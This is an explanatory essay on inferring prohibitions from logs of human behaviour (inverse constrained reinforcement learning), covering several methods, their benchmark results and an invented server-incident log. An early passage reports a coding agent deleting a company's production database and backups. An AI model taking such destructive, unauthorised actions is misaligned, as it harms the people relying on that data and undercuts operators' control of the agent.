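# Learning what must never be done from records of what people rarely do

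## What a log of human behaviour contains and what a prohibition requires

Constraint inference, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, means estimating the rules people were obeying from records of what they did. Researchers usually do this to give the rules to a machine, such as a self-driving car, a warehouse robot or a software agent that looks after servers. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. In the constrained version, it must also stay within limits. In the inverse version, a researcher tries to recover those limits from the behaviour of competent people. The result is a set of prohibitions, which are rules against taking an action, either always or in stated circumstances. The approach assumes that if people who know their job avoid an action that looks useful, something is probably wrong with it.

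Engineers write prohibitions by hand when the rules are few and fixed, but the right limit often depends on circumstances. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a car merging onto a highway. A short gap to the next car is fine in good weather and slow, dense traffic but dangerous in bad weather and fast, sparse traffic. Nobody has a table of safe gaps for every mix of speed, weather and congestion, although experienced drivers behave roughly as if they had one.

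Trial and error is a poor way to learn a prohibition, because the agent has to do what is prohibited. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which provides a management platform for rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that the database and all its backups were lost in nine seconds and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession*, which follows the account of the founder, Jer Crane, attributes the loss of the backups to a cloud provider that allegedly deleted them. Wicho's *Cruce de cables* (2026) reported that the loss was temporary. Still, an engineer who wanted an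 agent to learn by trial not to delete production databases would have to let it delete one, and probably several.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) starts from two difficulties. Constraints are hard to engineer by hand, and a learner that explores during training may break the constraint it is meant to learn. Records of what people already do seem to avoid both problems.

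### Logs, policies and constraints

A log records situations, the actions people took in them and, sometimes, the outcomes. Each entry can be written as $(s_i, a_i, y_i)$, for situation, action and outcome, though the outcome is often missing. Liu and colleagues define expert demonstrations as sequences of situations and actions. These sequences do not include the cost of breaking a constraint.

The behaviour policy, $\pi_b(a \mid s)$, is the probability with which the people in the log chose action $a$ in situation $s$. With enough entries anyone can estimate it by counting: if drivers met a yellow light 1,000 times and braked 700 times, $\pi_b(\text{brake} \mid \text{yellow})$ is about 0.7. (Papers on constraint inference commonly write $\pi_E$, with E for expert, because they assume that the people were good at the task and kept to the rules.)

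The usual model behind these symbols is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$ (the situations), a set of actions $A_s$ available in each state, the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is a strong assumption when the state contains only what somebody chose to log, since people may act on things they saw that nobody recorded.

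Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a constraint as a set of state-action pairs, $C \subseteq S \times A$, where $A$ is the set of all actions. Imposing the constraint removes the offending actions from the menu in each state:

$$A_s^C = A_s \setminus \{a \in A_s : (s,a) \in C\}$$

A rule against overtaking anywhere puts the pair ($s$, overtake) into $C$ for every $s$, while a rule against overtaking on bends does so only when $s$ is a bend. Zhang and colleagues use a function $c$ instead of a set and require $c(s,a) \le 0$ at every step, so the forbidden pairs are those where $c$ is positive.

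Both of these are hard constraints, meaning that no violation is acceptable. A soft constraint only caps the expected total cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a budget and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. A machine can satisfy a soft constraint and still occasionally do something terrible, provided the chance is small enough, so a rule that something must never be done requires a hard constraint.

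A prohibition is also different from a large negative score. Liu and colleagues show this with two routes to a goal. The short route earns 10 and the long route earns 9, yet the experts always take the long one. A learner could infer either a ban on the short route or a penalty of, say, 1.5, which lowers its value to 8.5. Both explanations fit everything the experts did, but they can lead to different behaviour when the rewards change. If the long route's reward falls to 8, a learner that inferred the penalty switches to the short route, because 8.5 is more than 8, while a learner that inferred the ban still avoids it.

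### What would have happened instead

Whether an action belongs in $C$ usually depends on what it would do. Statisticians and epidemiologists handle such questions with potential outcomes. Let $Y(a)$ be 1 if harm would follow from action $a$ in a given case, and 0 if it would not. Every case has a value for each possible action, but a person takes only one action, so the record can contain only one of these values. This is traditionally called the fundamental problem of causal inference (Bulbulia, 2024, *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*). *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (Watson, Glass and Petito, 2025) illustrates the problem with birth weight, since nobody can observe how much inflammation an adult who was born small would have had after being born at a normal weight.

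Average effects are easier to estimate. The average effect of taking action $a$ instead of $a'$ is $\mathbb{E}[Y(a)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(a')]$, and an analyst can estimate it from records under three conditions. Here $A$ denotes the action someone took, $Y$ the recorded outcome and $L$ the recorded circumstances.

- Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the named action: $Y = Y(a)$ whenever $A = a$. If "took a painkiller" covers one tablet for some people and an injection for others, the records cannot show what taking a painkiller does.
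- Exchangeability means that, among cases with the same recorded circumstances, the people who took an action and the people who did not would have had the same results on average had they swapped places: $Y(a)$ is independent of $A$ given $L$. People with umbrellas may well come home wetter than people without, but only because they carry umbrellas on rainy days.
- Positivity means that in every kind of recorded circumstance people had some chance of taking each action: $P(A = a \mid L = l) > 0$. In a town where every driver fits winter tyres in November, nobody can learn from the accident records how summer tyres behave on ice.

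*Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* describes consistency in clinical terms as every patient on a drug getting the same dose by the same route. *On the Uses and Abuses of Regression Models* treats the three conditions as sufficient only when the sample is representative, no data are missing and there are no measurement errors, requirements that few workplace logs come close to meeting.

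Bulbulia, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* that an analyst can check only positivity directly against the data. Watson and colleagues call exchangeability untestable from the data alone, so an analyst has to argue for it from knowledge of how people made their choices.

Bulbulia and colleagues ran into a failure of positivity themselves. They wanted to know how the well-being of New Zealanders would change if everyone who did not attend religious services began to. Only 2–3% of non-attenders start in any given year, so almost nobody in the data had the history needed to answer that question. They instead asked what would happen if each non-attender's probability of staying away fell to a fifth of its value. This is still a big change, since a person with a 3% chance of starting would now have a chance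 of about 81%. They judged that the data could support that comparison, but not one with a ten-fold reduction.

The better people obey a prohibition, the fewer outcomes of the forbidden action the log contains, and under perfect obedience it contains none. Bulbulia distinguishes between treatments that are possible but happen to be missing from the data and treatments that are impossible by nature, such as a hysterectomy for a male patient. A gap left by obedience looks the same in a log as either of these, because all three appear as a count of zero.

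### Rarely done and never to be done

The rarity of an action is a fact about $\pi_b$, whereas the claim that nobody should take it is about $C$ and depends on what the action would do and how much harm someone is willing to accept. Either can hold without the other. Many drivers speed every day even though they shouldn't, and almost nobody drives home by way of the next town even though doing so is acceptable.

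Constraint inference bridges the gap with an assumption. Liu and colleagues reason that if expert agents never visit certain locations, a learner can infer that those locations are likely to be unsafe. In the small simulated worlds where researchers often test these methods, this tends to be right, because the researchers put an obstacle on the map and gave the experts no other reason to go around. People at work have other reasons. They may rarely take an action because:

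- it does harm and they know it, as with driving through a red light;
- it is impossible for them. In an example from Scobee and Sastry, a car stays below 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine cannot, and both facts enter the model as constraints;
- they did not notice that they could. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes competent robot operators whose blocked view, among other handicaps, keeps them from demonstrating the best way to do a task;
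- it would achieve nothing;
- they keep it for special cases, as train passengers do with the emergency brake.

A learner that mistakes one of these reasons for another can make two kinds of error. Let $C^*$ be the set of pairs that a fully informed judge would forbid, and $\hat{C}$ the set that the learner forbids. A false prohibition is a pair in $\hat{C}$ but not in $C^*$, which means the learner forbids an acceptable action. Banning the emergency brake because passengers hardly ever pull it would be a serious example. A false permission is a pair in $C^*$ but not in $\hat{C}$, which means the learner allows an action it should have forbidden, such as a coding agent deleting a live database along with its backups.

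A learner can easily avoid one kind of error if it ignores the other. It will never refuse an acceptable action if it forbids nothing, and it will seldom allow a dangerous one if it forbids everything absent from the log. Liu and colleagues dismiss the second approach as a trivial solution. It is also not fully safe, because the log can include people breaking rules. In Scobee and Sastry's method, the algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so a single careless violation can produce a false permission.

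A false prohibition is also harder to detect than a false permission, which eventually shows up as damage. A machine that refuses an action produces no new evidence about it, so the mistake may never be discovered.

### A log of 100,000 server incidents

In an invented example, a company keeps a log of 100,000 incidents in which a server needed attention. Each entry records the engineer's action and whether the company lost data. An ordinary restart shuts the server down normally and starts it again. A snapshot restore returns the server to an earlier saved state. A forced restart cuts it off without waiting for running programs to finish. The possible actions also include deleting the standby copy, a second copy of the data kept ready in case the main one fails.

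| Action | Incidents | Share of incidents | Data losses | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restart | 96,880 | 96.88% | 1,938 | 2.0% |
| Snapshot restore | 2,080 | 2.08% | 24 | 1.2% |
| Forced restart | 1,040 | 1.04% | 26 | 2.5% |
| Deletion of the standby copy | 0 | 0% | no data | no data |

The learner gets only this table, which does not show, for instance, whether a usable backup existed at the time. The engineers may well have checked for one before they chose.

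Now the company wants a software agent to take over the work. Which of the four actions should it forbid?

If the agent goes by frequency, it will forbid deleting the standby copy, and perhaps also forced restarts and snapshot restores, which engineers chose in only about one incident in a hundred and one in fifty, respectively. If it goes by loss rates, it gets a different list, and it has no rate for deleting the standby copy. Snapshot restores, though rare, have the lowest loss rate in the table. Forced restarts have the highest, but only by a small margin. They led to 26 losses, compared with about 21 expected at the ordinary rate of 2.0%. These rates also come only from incidents in which engineers chose the action, which may be quite unlike those in which the agent would choose it.

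## How algorithms turn the absence of an action into a constraint

Forbidding every action missing from the log is too crude, so a constraint-inference algorithm needs a way to decide which absences suggest a prohibition. Most of these algorithms use reward. They treat an action's absence as evidence of a prohibition if the action would have brought a high reward, but give the absence little weight if the reward would have been low, because people then had no reason to take the action.

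### The constraint that best explains the log

Scobee and Sastry turned this idea into a calculation, maximum likelihood constraint inference, and many later methods build on it. They borrowed a model of behaviour from earlier research on inferring rewards. Let $\xi$ be a trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of situations and actions, such as one walk across a room, and let $R(\xi)$ be its total reward. People in the model favour high rewards but do not always pick the best trajectory:

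$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\xi'} e^{R(\xi')}$$

The normalising sum $Z$ runs over every possible trajectory and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, so the scale of the rewards matters as well as their order. If all the rewards were doubled, the model would represent people who optimise more strictly.

A constraint $C$ deletes every trajectory that contains a forbidden pair of situation and action. The sum over what remains, $Z(C)$, is smaller, so each surviving trajectory becomes more likely. If $C$ deletes none of the $N$ demonstrations in the log $\mathcal{D}$, their joint probability is

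$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\xi_i)}$$

If $C$ deletes even one of the observed trajectories, the probability is zero. Otherwise, the constraint appears only in the denominator, so the best $C$ makes $Z(C)$ as small as possible without ruling out anything that people did. The algorithm therefore looks for the rule that blocks the trajectories people would most probably have followed had there been no rule.

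If the choice of $C$ were unrestricted, this procedure would ban every pair missing from the log. Scobee and Sastry avoid that by letting the algorithm add only one simple constraint at a time, on a single state, action or feature (a property of the situation, such as wet ground). In each round, the algorithm adds the constraint that removes the most remaining probability. It stops when a new constraint no longer improves the fit by more than a set threshold. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, here those of the predicted and recorded trajectories.

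### Three routes and ten people

Suppose three routes lead to the same place, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and none of ten people takes the best one. With all routes open, $Z = e^2 + e^1 + e^0 \approx 11.11$. With the best route closed, $Z(C) = e^1 + e^0 \approx 3.72$. Closing it makes each person's choice almost three times as likely, and all ten choices together a little over 56,500 times as likely. This factor doesn't depend on how the ten divide between the other two routes, because the reward terms for the routes they took cancel in the ratio.

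Now suppose the analyst misjudged the route, and it was really worth −1 to these people because it goes over a steep hill. Then $Z$ is only 4.09 with the route open, and closing it multiplies the likelihood of the same ten journeys by about 2.6.

In both cases, the log shows ten people avoiding the route. With a reward of 2, the model predicts that about two-thirds of people would take the route if it were open, so ten refusals in a row would be very unlikely. With a reward of −1, it predicts that only 9% would take it, so all ten would avoid it by chance 39% of the time. It would take 116 people avoiding the hilly route to give as much evidence of a closure as ten people avoiding the tempting one. Nearly all the evidence for the closure therefore comes from the analyst's assumption about how tempting the route is.

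Because of the stopping rule, a route's reward can determine whether the algorithm closes it at all. Closing a route improves the fit by $\ln(Z/Z(C))$, which is 1.09 if the route's reward is 2 and 0.094 if it is −1. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main experiments, the algorithm would close the route in the first case but not in the second.

The number of people does not enter that formula, which has an odd consequence for the invented server log. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm would ban deleting the standby copy only if the assumed rewards implied that engineers under no prohibition would do it in at least 9.5% of incidents. A longer log would not help. At a predicted share of one incident in 1,000, the ban would multiply the likelihood of 100,000 incidents without a deletion by a 44-digit number, yet it would improve the fit by only 0.001. (The algorithm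 could not ban any of the other three actions outright, because each appears in the log.)

In Scobee and Sastry's simulation, agents crossed a nine-by-nine grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. One of the true rules banned diagonal moves up and to the left. Agents had little reason to move that way even without the rule, so the algorithm did not find it. Missing the rule is harmless while the goal stays on the right, but a robot that later had to reach the upper left would wrongly treat those moves as allowed. Lowering the threshold for accepting a rule would catch more rules like this one, but it would also produce more false prohibitions, especially when there are few demonstrations.

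They also tested the method with sixteen volunteers, who walked to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It missed some of the squares the obstacle covered, though the squares it did mark made the others unlikely destinations. It also marked three squares where there was no obstacle.

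For this test, Scobee and Sastry estimated the reward from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. Few workplaces could provide such data. If a company has always forbidden deleting standby copies, for example, its log doesn't show how people would act without that rule.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

A list of forbidden squares is practical on a small grid but not on a road, where speed and distance vary continuously. Later methods replace the list with a neural network that scores each pair of situation and action. Liu and colleagues describe the usual training loop in their survey. An imitating agent learns to maximise reward under the current constraint, and the network then learns to score the agent's behaviour as infeasible and the demonstrations as feasible. If the agent and the people visit the same places, the network is trained to score those places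 both ways and can misclassify safe situations.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat this loop as a game with two players:

$$\max_{c}\; \max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\pi}\; \Big[ J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c) \Big]$$

Here $J(\pi, f)$ is the average total of $f$ that a policy $\pi$ collects, $\pi_E$ is the experts' policy, $r$ is the reward, $c$ measures violation of the constraint and $\lambda$ is the weight on that violation. The policy player finds the most rewarding behaviour that breaks the current constraint no more than the experts do. The constraint player then picks the constraint that most separates all the policies found so far from the experts. This usually forbids something rewarding that the experts did not do. The policy player then repeats its search under the new constraint.

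Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the constraints found will produce a policy that earns as much reward as the experts and breaks the true constraint barely more than they do. This holds even if the experts are not the best possible safe performers, as long as the true constraint is among the candidates. The guarantee covers behaviour on the same task. Two constraints that differ only in places the experts never visit fit the demonstrations equally well, and the proof does not establish which is right.

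With a single task, the constraint player can win by forbidding everything the experts did not do. Kim and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different rewards but a shared constraint. A person making toast and a person washing dishes move around a kitchen differently, but neither breaks the plates. The constraint must allow everything any expert did and forbid the shortcuts that each expert could have taken in their own task but didn't.

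The effect is clearest in a simulated maze with ten tasks, each with its own combination of start and goal. Kim and colleagues mapped their results on 100 cells, 64 of them open. A network trained on one task marked 15 open cells as wall, which would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training a separate network for each task and combining them afterwards did not help. Averaging their outputs left 16 false walls, and taking the maximum left 33. A single network trained on all ten tasks at once marked every cell correctly.

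That is good evidence that variety in what people want helps to locate a prohibition. For the server log, it suggests looking at incidents in which operators had different aims, including some where a full disk makes deleting the standby copy attractive. But to identify a constraint uniquely without further assumptions, Kim and colleagues need as many distinct optimal policies as there are pairs of state and action, and each expert must have had something to gain by breaking the rule. A ten-by-ten grid with four possible moves would require 400 policies.

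### The highway benchmark

The maze's true constraints were known, as is usual in simulations, but nobody knows exactly which limits real drivers observe. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore put artificial experts into recorded traffic. They cut highway recordings into 3,041 scenarios. In each run, an agent controls one car while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. The researchers imposed either a speed limit of 40 metres per second (144 km/h) or a minimum distance of 20 metres, trained agents that knew the limit, and used those agents' drives as demonstrations.

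The benchmark uses real traffic but artificial experts, so it cannot show whether a method recovers the limits that human drivers observe. It does show how well four methods recover a known limit in realistic surroundings, and they did poorly. Agents trained on the inferred constraints broke the speed limit in 14% to 33% of runs and the distance limit in 19% to 41%. The continuous version of Scobee and Sastry's method had rates of 31% and 41%. The method with the lowest rates subtracts a penalty from the reward for each suspected violation, but its car drove very badly, with average rewards of −19.3 and −17.0, compared with 0.97 and 4.60 for the highest-scoring methods.

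The benchmark also includes simulated robots, for which the researchers chose limits by experiment so that they would "matter", meaning that an agent that does not know the limit tends to break it to gain reward. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, because a limit that no agent would cross cannot show how they differ. But it means that the tests mostly contain the prohibitions that these methods are best at finding. They provide little evidence about whether the methods can find a rule like the one against deleting a standby copy, which is very important but which engineers may seldom be tempted to break.

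### A second dataset of possible violations

All the methods so far let the learner practise, at least in a simulator, and compare its own high-reward behaviour with the experts'. Without a simulator, practising may mean breaking the rule in the real world. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduces ICSDICE, an offline method that learns from a fixed dataset instead.

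Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that ICSDICE looks for "superior distributions", which are patterns of behaviour that would earn more reward than the experts did. Each pattern is described by how often it visits each pair of situation and action. If the experts earned as much as anyone can while obeying the rule, every superior pattern must break it somewhere. The algorithm therefore assigns a cost to at least one pair in each pattern, choosing pairs that the experts never visited. Another term keeps the patterns close to behaviour in the dataset, since estimates of reward elsewhere would be guesswork.

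The experts' own records contain little of that behaviour, so ICSDICE also uses records made under policies that may have violated the constraint. Quan and colleagues tested it on simulated robots, with a dataset of 50,000 expert transitions (single steps from one state to the next) and 200,000 from worse policies. The worse transitions are easy to generate in a simulator. For the server company, the equivalent would be the log of a careless team, or of an earlier agent that sometimes deleted standby copies, and it would include real damage.

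Burnwal and Bhatt's offline method, OSIL, also uses a second dataset, made up of trajectories explicitly marked as non-preferred. Their model estimates how likely a given behaviour is to be non-preferred, without needing reward or cost labels. This requires more human judgement but relies less on the assumption that people were tempted to do what they avoided. Someone must still have produced the bad behaviour, whether in earnest or as a demonstration.

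### Counterfactual KKT

In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed Counterfactual KKT, a method that does not need the second dataset. It uses only demonstrations that satisfy the constraint and generates the violations itself.

The letters stand for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, whose conditions describe the best solution to a problem with limits. A driver in a hurry who holds exactly 100 km/h on an empty road, in a car that could go faster, is probably at a limit. The reward still rises with speed, so something must be pushing back. For a known reward $r$ and a constraint $c \le 0$, the conditions require the two forces to balance:

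$$\nabla \left[ -r + \lambda c + \nu^{\top}\big(\hat f(x,u) - x'\big) \right] = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda c = 0$$

In this formula, $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action, $x'$ is the next state, and $\hat f$ is a model of what the action does. The multiplier $\lambda$ measures how strongly the constraint affects the choice of action, and it is zero whenever the person is away from the limit. $\nu$ is the corresponding multiplier for the laws of motion.

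The method has three stages:

1. A neural network learns $\hat f$ from the demonstrations alone.
2. A second network learns a constraint that makes the demonstrations satisfy the conditions above as nearly as possible. Extra terms penalise it for declaring the experts' actions forbidden and for placing the limit far away from everything they did.
3. The method takes short stretches of a demonstration, 24 steps long, adds random noise to the actions and uses $\hat f$ to predict where the altered actions would have led. It keeps the altered stretches that would have earned more than the original and trains the constraint network to label them infeasible.

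To decide whether an altered stretch earned more, Zhang and colleagues add up its rewards and an estimate $\hat V$ of what could still be earned from its final state, and subtract the same total for the expert's own actions, also run through the model:

$$\hat A = G_{\text{altered}} - G_{\text{expert}}, \qquad G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{23} r_{23} + \gamma^{24}\, \hat V(x_{24})$$

Here $G$ is the total for one version of the stretch, $r_0$ to $r_{23}$ are the rewards of its 24 steps, $x_{24}$ is the state it ends in, and $\gamma$ again makes later amounts count for less. The estimate of the future is meant to exclude stretches that gain a little now but leave the robot in a hopeless position.

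Zhang and colleagues prove that a positive $\hat A$ implies a violation if the expert was the best possible, the model is exact and $\hat V$ is the true value of the best permitted continuation. If the altered stretch had been permitted, the expert could have earned more by following it, so the expert would not have been the best possible. They do not expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice. Even when the conditions hold, the proof shows only that at least one of the 24 steps breaks the rule, whereas the training raises the average score of the whole stretch. Permitted steps next to a forbidden one therefore tend to look forbidden too.

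#### Results

Zhang and colleagues first tried a simpler version, without invented behaviour, on problems where they knew the form of the constraint and lacked only one number. In one problem, a wall stood at −3, with the permitted area on the side of larger numbers. The estimate from a single demonstration was −2.98. For another robot with the same wall, the estimate was −2.05, which wrongly forbids a strip almost one unit wide. ICSDICE's estimate for that robot was −3.99, which wrongly permits a strip of about the same width.

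The full method was then tested on recovering obstacles of unknown shape in four simulated mazes. The score was the area shared by the true and predicted obstacles divided by the area covered by either, so a perfect map scores 1. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425, although ICSDICE also had 7,000 transitions that could include violations. The researchers marked the worst-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden for every method, so the comparison tests how well each method locates obstacles, but not how well it determines how much to forbid.

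Five harder tasks with simulated walking and running robots test both. In the table below, violations are the number of time steps, out of 1,000, at which the trained robot broke the limit. The last two columns describe the 200,000 transitions from worse policies, which Counterfactual KKT was not given while learning the constraint.

| Task and limit | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, Counterfactual KKT | Transitions truly permitted | Transitions the learned constraint permits |
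|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 77.4% | 68.1% |
| Ant, joint movement | 82.3 | 15.3 | 63.2% | 52.8% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 45.3% | 24.1% |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51.2% | 36.0% |
| Walker, speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 25.9% | 20.3% |

Counterfactual KKT had between 35% and 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE, depending on the task. But some robots still broke a limit at 54 or 74 steps in 1,000, so they had not learned that they must never do so. The learned constraint was also too strict on all five tasks, and on the hopper it rejected at least 47% of the allowed transitions. The robots also still relied on the second dataset. After learning the constraint, they learned to move using all 250,000 transitions except those the constraint rejected.

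Zhang and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. When they trained the constraint only on invented behaviour, it rejected every transition on all five tasks. Two of the resulting robots never broke the limit, but they earned about zero reward. When they trained it only on the conditions for the demonstrations, it permitted too many transitions on four tasks, including 99% of them on the first ant task. The invented violations help rank situations from safe to dangerous, and the demonstrations help place the limit on that ranking.

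#### Where the model has no data

The method trains the model $\hat f$ only on demonstrations, then uses it to predict behaviour they do not contain. In the robot tasks, actions range from −1 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so more than 60% of the altered actions end up at −1 or 1. After several such steps, the model may be predicting motion in states unlike any in the demonstrations. If it wrongly predicts that an action leads to a high reward, the method will label a harmless stretch infeasible. Zhang and colleagues list this reliance on the model outside the demonstrations as one of the method's limitations.

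They checked the invented stretches against the true constraints. Between 92% and 100% of the stretches the method kept contained at least one forbidden state, and between 75% and 100% of all the states in them were forbidden. These figures are encouraging, but they come from applying the true constraint to states the model predicted, so they do not show whether a real robot taking the same actions would have reached those states.

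A model of a robot's joints can extrapolate slightly beyond the demonstrations because the same physics applies there. The server log has no incident in which anyone deleted the standby copy, so a model trained on it would have to guess the consequences from restarts and restores. Inventing the missing incidents does not answer the separate question of how much can be inferred about an action with so little supporting data.

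### Known rewards, good choices and a complete view

Every method that infers a prohibition from an unused opportunity requires information about how much reward the opportunity offered. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that researchers generally assume the reward is known, because many combinations of reward and constraint would explain the same behaviour. Some methods learn both together, which makes the ambiguity worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a milder departure from this assumption by replacing the true reward with a neural network trained to reproduce it. Violations rose from 15.3 to 89.4 steps per 1,000 on the second ant task and from 54.3 to 133.5 on the half-cheetah. Training the network to match the slope of the true reward as well reduced these to 67.0 and 51.1, but supplying that slope requires already knowing the reward quite well.

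The methods also assume that people choose well among the things they are allowed to do, though some tolerate more error than others. Random noise in the experts' actions kept Kim and colleagues' method from recovering the exact constraint, but the policy it learned was still as safe as the experts and earned more reward. In the benchmark, Liu and colleagues added violations to 20%, 50% and then 80% of the demonstrations, and performance fell as the share rose. The continuous version of Scobee and Sastry's method held up best at the lower shares, but it also dropped sharply at 80%. Both tests used random mistakes. People at work also make systematic ones, such as never considering an option, and an option someone never considered looks just like one they rejected.

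Finally, the formulas assume that the recorded state includes everything people acted on. This holds almost automatically in the simulated tests. In the highway benchmark, for instance, the controlled car receives only part of the traffic situation, but so does the expert agent, which drives in the same environment. The assumption fails for the server log because the log has no entry for backups. A constraint learned from it must therefore treat incidents with a usable backup the same as incidents without one.

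## What an avoided action can mean other than harm

Even if the log described every situation completely, including the state of the backups, an action could be absent for several reasons. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travellers' preferences from their routes, notes that choices reveal what people value only relative to what they could do, what they knew and how the world would respond. A learner that is wrong about any of these may infer a preference or a rule that doesn't exist. People may not take a harmless action because they don't know about it, because it would put them (but not somebody better equipped) in a hopeless position, or because they want something else.

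### Options that people lacked or overlooked

A shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and leaves a cheaper, fuller packet on the shelf may not have noticed the cheaper one. A robot watching might instead conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses this example to introduce errors about the choice set, meaning the options a person could take and actually considered.

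In their model, a person with choice set $O$ picks option $o$ with probability

$$P(o \mid \theta, O) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(o)}}{\sum_{o' \in O} e^{\beta r_\theta(o')}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the person's preferences, $r_\theta(o)$ is the reward of the option under those preferences, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. Economists and roboticists call this Boltzmann choice, and Scobee and Sastry's model of whole trajectories has the same form. To infer $\theta$ from $o$, the robot has to guess which options belong in the sum, because it never sees the ones the person turned down.

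Freedman and colleagues study the inference of rewards, but the formula also implies a problem for inferring prohibitions. An option's term drops out of the sum whether the option is forbidden or people fail to notice it. The recorded choices are therefore equally likely whether a rule kept everyone off the best route or nobody knew the route existed. Recording more journeys of the same kind cannot distinguish the two explanations.

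People can also avoid an action because some of them don't know about it. In the earlier example, ten people all avoided a route with a reward of 2. If they all knew about the route and it was open, the chance that all ten would avoid it is about 1 in 56,500. If each had only a 1 in 10 chance of knowing about it, that chance rises to about 1 in 2.

#### Five kinds of mismatch

Freedman and colleagues simulated a person whose real choice set was $O_H$ and a robot that assumed a different one, $O_R$. They used four 20-by-20 grids with a goal and patches of lava. The person demonstrated the best path in $O_H$, and the robot inferred from it how much the person cared about lava and about time. They then compared this robot's behaviour with that of a robot given the real choice set. Regret is the reward lost through the wrong assumption, and it is negative when the assumption helps.

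They drew six random pairs of choice sets on each grid for each of five classes.

| Class | Did the person have the best option? | The robot's assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Omits some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Omits some and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options, including the best one | 0.228 |
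| B3 | No | Omits some and adds others, including the best one | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so wrong assumptions often did no damage. A single B3 case had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of that class's mean.

B3 can go so badly because the person's choice may be the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, the person had only two poor paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list omitted the other poor path but included shorter paths with less lava. The robot assumed that the person had rejected these and concluded that the person preferred longer paths with more lava, the opposite of the truth. This can't happen in B2 if the person had at least two options of different value, because the robot's list then includes something worse that the person rejected. It can't happen in the A classes either, because there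 the person chose the best of all the options.

If A1 and A2 cases are equally likely, their regrets cancel out and the expected regret is zero. This is because the person would demonstrate the same path with either choice set, so swapping the two sets turns an A1 case into an A2 case with equal and opposite regret. Adding options can even help, since the person would have turned them down. Outside a simulation, the two cases are probably not equally likely, because whoever programs the learner has usually read the list of available commands and many of the people in the log have not.

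On a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues tried a more realistic bias. The person took "goal" to mean the end of the walk and considered only paths that finished there. The robot's list also included a path that avoided the lava but finished elsewhere. The person therefore demonstrated a long path through lava. The robot assumed that they had rejected the lava-free path, and so badly misjudged their preferences. Overlooking this one path led to a regret of 0.666, a third of the value of reaching the goal.

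Because B3 did the most damage, Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set, one that at least includes whatever the person rejected. But in constraint inference, if the learner adds an attractive option that nobody considered, everybody will seem to have deliberately avoided it, and the learner is likely to forbid it. Zhang and colleagues' Counterfactual KKT runs the same risk with the alternatives it generates.

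#### Evidence about the choice set

To tell an overlooked option from a forbidden one, a researcher needs to know what people could do and what they looked at. The server company could check which accounts had the right to delete a standby copy. If none of the engineers' accounts had it, the lack of deletions in 100,000 incidents is not evidence of the engineers' judgement, though it might be evidence of the judgement of the administrator who set up the accounts. If the engineers did have the right, it would help to know whether any of them had opened the deletion screen and then cancelled. The company could also tell half of its engineers about a little-used option, such as the snapshot restore, and see whether they began to use it.

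It is harder to record what people paid attention to than what they had access to. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a related problem in which people compare two items and their answers are a filtered measurement of what they would prefer after considering all the relevant information. The learner needs to estimate those preferences, but its data show only how often people choose each item.

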